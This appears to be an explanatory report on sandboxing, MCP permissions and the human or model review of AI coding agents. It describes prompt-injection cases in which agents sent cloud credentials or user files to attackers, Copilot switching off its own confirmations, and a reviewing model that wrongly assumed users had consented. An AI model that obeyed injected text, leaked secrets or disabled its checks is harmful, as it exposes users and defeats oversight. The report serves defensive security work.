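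Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. One step told Claude to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, Anthropic's classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing traffic would have prevented this.

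### Why the file limits need the network limits

Either limit is easy to get around without the other. Take hostile code that runs as part of a test:

| File limits | Network limits | What the code could do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Anything the user could do |
| Yes | No | Read login keys and send them out |
| No | Yes | Change a startup file or the agent's settings, so that a program outside the sandbox connects to the network later |
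| Yes | Yes | Damage the project, or leak data through an approved site |

In the second row, the file limits stop the code from changing the system but not from reading it, and the code needs only one connection to steal what it reads. In the third row, the code can't send anything itself, but it can plant a command that runs the next time the user opens a terminal, when no network limit applies.

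The sandbox also has to enforce its network limit on programs that would otherwise ignore it. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox changed settings that some programs check before connecting, so that their connections failed. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the settings and connect directly. OpenAI replaced it with a firewall rule and a separate Windows account for the agent's commands, even though installing these requires an administrator's permission. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no route to the network except through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination.

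Suppose a developer with this sandbox is targeted by the Agentjacking attack, in which a false error report leads the agent to install the attacker's package. If the developer has approved the package registry, the package's installation script still runs. It can read the cloud keys on the machine unless the developer has blocked those files, but it can't send them directly to the attacker's server without a new approval. In the mode that bypasses permissions, however, Claude Code lets commands connect to unlisted sites unless the user has made the list strict.

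### Leaks through an approved site

Data can also leak through a site on the list. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could connect to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that hostile instructions in a file could include the attacker's key to that service. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

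Anthropic now compares an entry on such a list to a capability, because approving a site grants every function the site offers. It therefore changed the proxy to let a request through to the service only if the request carries the session's own token, so a key supplied by an attacker no longer works. An ordinary user can't do the same for every site. Claude Code's documentation warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, and that by default the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

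Keeping secrets out of the sandbox avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts work. The agent has no network connection by default. Claude Code's web version keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox. Commands inside the sandbox use a limited credential, and a proxy adds the real token only after checks, such as whether a change is going to the configured branch. An injection could still put bad code on that branch, but it couldn't steal the user's token.

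### Changes that run outside the sandbox later

An agent can still do damage inside the project folder under both limits, and the damage may spread beyond it. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter. An agent could alter the project's installed copy, which is in a folder that Git often ignores, so the change might not appear in a list of modified files. If the user's editor runs that copy whenever it saves a file, the altered program runs outside the sandbox with the user's permissions. OpenAI relies on the model's training to make this less likely.

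The signing key is exposed for a similar reason. It is in the project's source folder, where the sandbox allows writing, so the fixture could still replace it. CapScope would refuse the change if the runner attempted it with an editing tool, but not if the fixture made it during the tests. To stop the fixture as well, the tests would have to run in a sandbox that can't write to the source folder. Claude Code's sub-agents share the main session's sandbox settings, so a developer would have to run the tests in a separate session without write access to `src/`. The session that makes the repair could then keep its write access without running the attacker's code.

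## Permission prompts and what MCP leaves to developers

Several of the defences described so far leave the hardest decision to the user. CaMeL prompts the user about an unfamiliar recipient, and Claude Code's sandbox prompts the user before a command connects to a new site. MCP's specification also relies on the user, but it lets developers decide when to prompt and what to show.

### What the July 2026 revision requires

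The Model Context Protocol overview, in its draft of July 2026, says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, so the sentence is not a formal requirement. The specification gives such words a fixed meaning only in capitals, where MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may depart from for good reason, and MAY marks an option. The overview also says that the protocol can't enforce its principles on consent.

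The detailed pages use the capitals, and on consent they only recommend:

| Subject | Required | Recommended | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a tool call | Nothing | Ask for confirmation, show the arguments and let a person refuse | Which calls need a prompt and what it looks like |
| Authorisation | A server that uses MCP's scheme accepts only tokens issued for it | Clients request only the permissions they need | Whether to use the scheme at all |
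| Annotations | Clients treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Nothing specific | Which servers count as trusted |

A host that runs every call without asking can therefore still conform to the specification.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) covers servers that clients reach over the web. Servers on the user's machine should take their credentials from the environment, so the rules on permissions don't apply to a local server such as Anthropic's Git server. An access token for a web server carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. The client first requests the scopes the server specifies or, if the server specifies none, all those on its published list. The list is supposed to be minimal, but the server's developer decides what goes on it.

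Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a call needs a permission that the token lacks, the client requests a new token with the missing scope and every scope it requested before, so that other tasks keep the permissions they need. But an agent that wrote one file in the morning may still have write access when it reads a hostile ticket in the afternoon. The page describes no step for giving a scope back.

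The rules are much stricter about logging in. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires a server that connects clients to another company's service to show a consent page that names the client and lists the permissions it wants. This guards against what the document calls a confused deputy problem, in which a malicious client tricks the login system into giving it access that the user never approved. The GitHub leak was different because the user had approved the access, and a stranger's text then determined how the agent used it.

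Most of the security changes in the July revision also concern logins. The announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists stricter checks on who issued a login and a rule against reusing a client's credentials with another issuer. These login changes don't affect what a model does with the text of a support ticket. Akamai says the revision eliminates several older risks, including session hijacking, but warns that new features such as long-running background tasks create others.

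Two other changes are more relevant to an agent's privileges. Web requests now carry the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block a record-deletion tool without parsing the whole message. A rule that allows email only to colleagues would also require the recipient's address, which is in a header only if the server's developer chose to copy it there.

The revision also deprecates Roots, a feature through which a client tells a server which folders to work in. Model Context Protocol suggests passing folders as tool arguments or setting them in the server's configuration instead. Configuration is the safer way to limit an agent because the owner writes it, whereas the model fills in tool arguments and injected text can change them. The server still has to check each path against the configured folders, which Anthropic's Git server at first failed to do.

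### Labels that a server writes about itself

A server can attach annotations to a tool, such as hints that the tool only reads data or that its changes are destructive. By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may make destructive changes.

As with WebMCP, whoever runs the server writes both a tool's annotations, such as a read-only label, and its code, and the protocol doesn't check that they match. A host that skips the permission prompt for read-only tools would run a tool wrongly labelled read-only without asking the user. Model Context Protocol therefore requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers.

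A client can still use an unknown server's labels when they mark a tool as dangerous, because an attacker gains very little by applying that label to a safe tool. The client can ignore labels that mark a tool as safe, since an attacker gains a lot by faking those. This policy loses only some convenience.

Accurate labels have limits too, because GitHub's tool for creating a pull request has the same label whether the agent publishes a corrected typo or the owner's salary. A March post by Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses adding one label for tools that can send data out and another for changes that the user can undo. It also describes a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub to label results as well as tools. Under his rules, a session's sensitivity would rise when private data entered it and never fall, much as in the SAMOS gateway. The July revision's list of changes doesn't include his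 proposal.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

With MCP's stdio transport, a host starts a local server by running the command in its configuration. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this design a systemic vulnerability. Anthropic's official software kits run whatever command an application passes to them, so a stranger whose input can set that command can run anything on the machine.

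OX's best argument is that so many developers made the same mistake. OX sent more than 30 reports to individual projects and ran commands on six live platforms. It argues that Anthropic could have protected all of these projects at once by limiting the kits to an approved list of commands or to commands declared in a manifest.

OX's figures for scale need more caution. The 150 million downloads it cites include many copies of software that never pass a stranger's input to that setting. OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*; the often-repeated figure of 200,000 is an estimate.

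Anthropic declined to change the design. According to flyingpenguin, it told OX that running the command is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and "a secure default". It considers application developers responsible for checking the input. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two popular toolkits, gave OX much the same answer.

There is a good argument for this position, since a function for starting programs has to accept a program's name, and an owner needs that to set up a local server. An approved list would also give limited protection, because many servers start through general tools such as Python or npx, which runs JavaScript packages, and either can run almost anything. OX's own list of vulnerabilities includes Upsonic, an application whose approved list an attacker could bypass through the arguments to npx. A manifest would be stricter, but someone who publishes a malicious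 server also writes its manifest.

Anthropic is right that starting a program isn't a flaw in itself, but OX has the better argument about defaults. A kit that blocked undeclared commands would have required one extra setting from developers who need them and kept many others from making a serious mistake.

This design question is largely separate from prompt injection. Only one of the ten vulnerabilities in OX's list, the one in the code editor Windsurf, starts with an injection. Most of the others start with a web form or settings page, and the attacker doesn't have to fool a model. The other nine would remain even if the model ignored every injection. A safer kit also would not stop injected text from misusing a server that the owner installed on purpose.

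Injection matters when an agent can edit the configuration that holds the command, as in the CurXecute attack on Cursor. OX considers Windsurf, Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI vulnerable, but found that only the attack on Windsurf required no action from the user. Cursor replied that its behaviour was intended, because the user has to click to accept the edit. How safe the other four are therefore depends on what users do when the prompt appears.

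### What a click approves

A typical permission prompt names a tool, shows some or all of the arguments and lets the user allow the call once, allow the tool from then on, or refuse. Allowing the tool from then on causes the most trouble, because the danger usually lies in the arguments, such as a recipient or a file path, and these change with every call. Someone who permanently allows a mail tool after checking one message has also approved later messages to people they don't know.

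A permission rule that allows any shell command starting with `python` allows any program written in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules for Python or similar interpreters, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any command. The post doesn't specify whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions altogether.

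Users who get prompts approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 percent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But seeing mostly harmless commands also gets users into the habit of approving without reading. If a developer saw 100 prompts a day and one in 5,000 was dangerous, they could approve everything for about ten weeks of work before a dangerous one appeared, while reading each prompt would take time every day.

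Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they do read some requests. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and describe the work in ordinary language. But users also reject plans for being poorly thought out, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. They then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions.

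| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the totals and the two counts where the reviewers disagreed, and the other two counts are calculated from those. The testers caught 143 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode caught 937, or 89 percent. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

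The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful on their own machines. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more alert than usual. Anthropic also ran the study to support a change to its own product. Even so, the 13.6 percent figure would have to be heavily biased for the safeguard to be dependable in practice. The commands were also obvious, and a redirected email with a plausible address would be harder to notice.

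### Saving prompts for consequential actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The harness sorts actions into three groups:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and undo them.
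3. A reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool results, so hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly. If the reviewing model blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user about each action. Auto mode also suspends broad rules, such as the one for Python, that would otherwise let commands skip the review.

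The second group is the weak point in the defense against prompt injection, because a harmful line in a test file never reaches the reviewing model if the developer runs the tests by hand.

In the earlier post, the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous ones that Claude had attempted in real use. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It treated approval of a task as approval of every way of doing it, a mistake people also make with permission prompts. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

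Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic commissioned, tested auto mode against injections by running 72 scenarios ten times each on three Claude models. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. But even without any review, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average, or about 2 attempts in 2,160. The models themselves resisted nearly all the injections, so there were very few for auto mode to stop.

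Review had a clearer effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's own automatic review. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so these rates don't show what an attacker could do after studying either reviewer.

Anthropic still recommends that people check an agent's actions themselves when it changes important production systems. A permission prompt is more likely to work if it is rare and shows the argument that matters, such as the full recipient address. The agent also has to be unable to alter or disable the prompt, whereas Copilot could switch off its confirmations by editing a settings file.

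MCP servers can request confirmation too. Under the July revision, a server can respond to a call by specifying what input it still needs from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, which hosts databases, says this will let its tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data. The server has more information than the host about what a query will do, so it can show the user a more precise question, but a malicious server won't request confirmation.

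TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* calls this MCP's first native way to pause inside an action, though earlier revisions already let a server ask the user a question, but only over a connection that stayed open. TinyFish also warns that if a server has already started a payment when it asks its question, the repeated call could pay twice. It quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that protection against such repeats "is not directly enforced by MCP", so the server's developer has to add it.

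### Official and professional guidance

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" when an AI application can do more than it should. It lists three causes: tools the task doesn't need, permissions wider than the task needs, and freedom to take serious actions without a check.

| Guidance | Main request | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCP specification, July 2026 | Let a person refuse tool calls, and distrust labels from untrusted servers | Binds only developers who choose to conform, and consent is only a recommendation |
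| OWASP on excessive agency | Remove unneeded tools, narrow permissions and have a person approve high-impact actions | Voluntary |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025 | Assume that injection can succeed, and lower the model's privileges when it processes an outsider's text | Advice |
| NSA on MCP, May 2026 | Don't rely on the protocol to make repeated calls safe | Advice |

OWASP would involve a person based on what the agent is about to do, such as sending a payment, while David C's rule for the National Cyber Security Centre takes effect based on what the agent has read. In the GitHub leak, a developer following OWASP might not have required approval, since opening a pull request is routine for a coding agent. Under David C's rule, the agent would have lost access to the private repositories as soon as it opened the stranger's issue. But the rule, like SAMOS, would also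 block work on genuine bug reports that needs private code, and OWASP's approach is more practical for that work.

OWASP also recommends that the receiving system check whether an action is authorised instead of relying on the model to do so. This works only when credentials are narrow, as the GitHub leak showed.

A company can make any of this advice binding on its own staff through contracts, purchasing rules or software settings. Claude Code lets administrators choose the permission mode that sessions start in and add actions that auto mode should refuse even when an employee asks for them. The reviewing model applies these refusals, so it could miss an action it should refuse. The refusals also stop applying when an employee leaves auto mode, so an administrator who wants a firm limit has to set it in the credentials or the sandbox.
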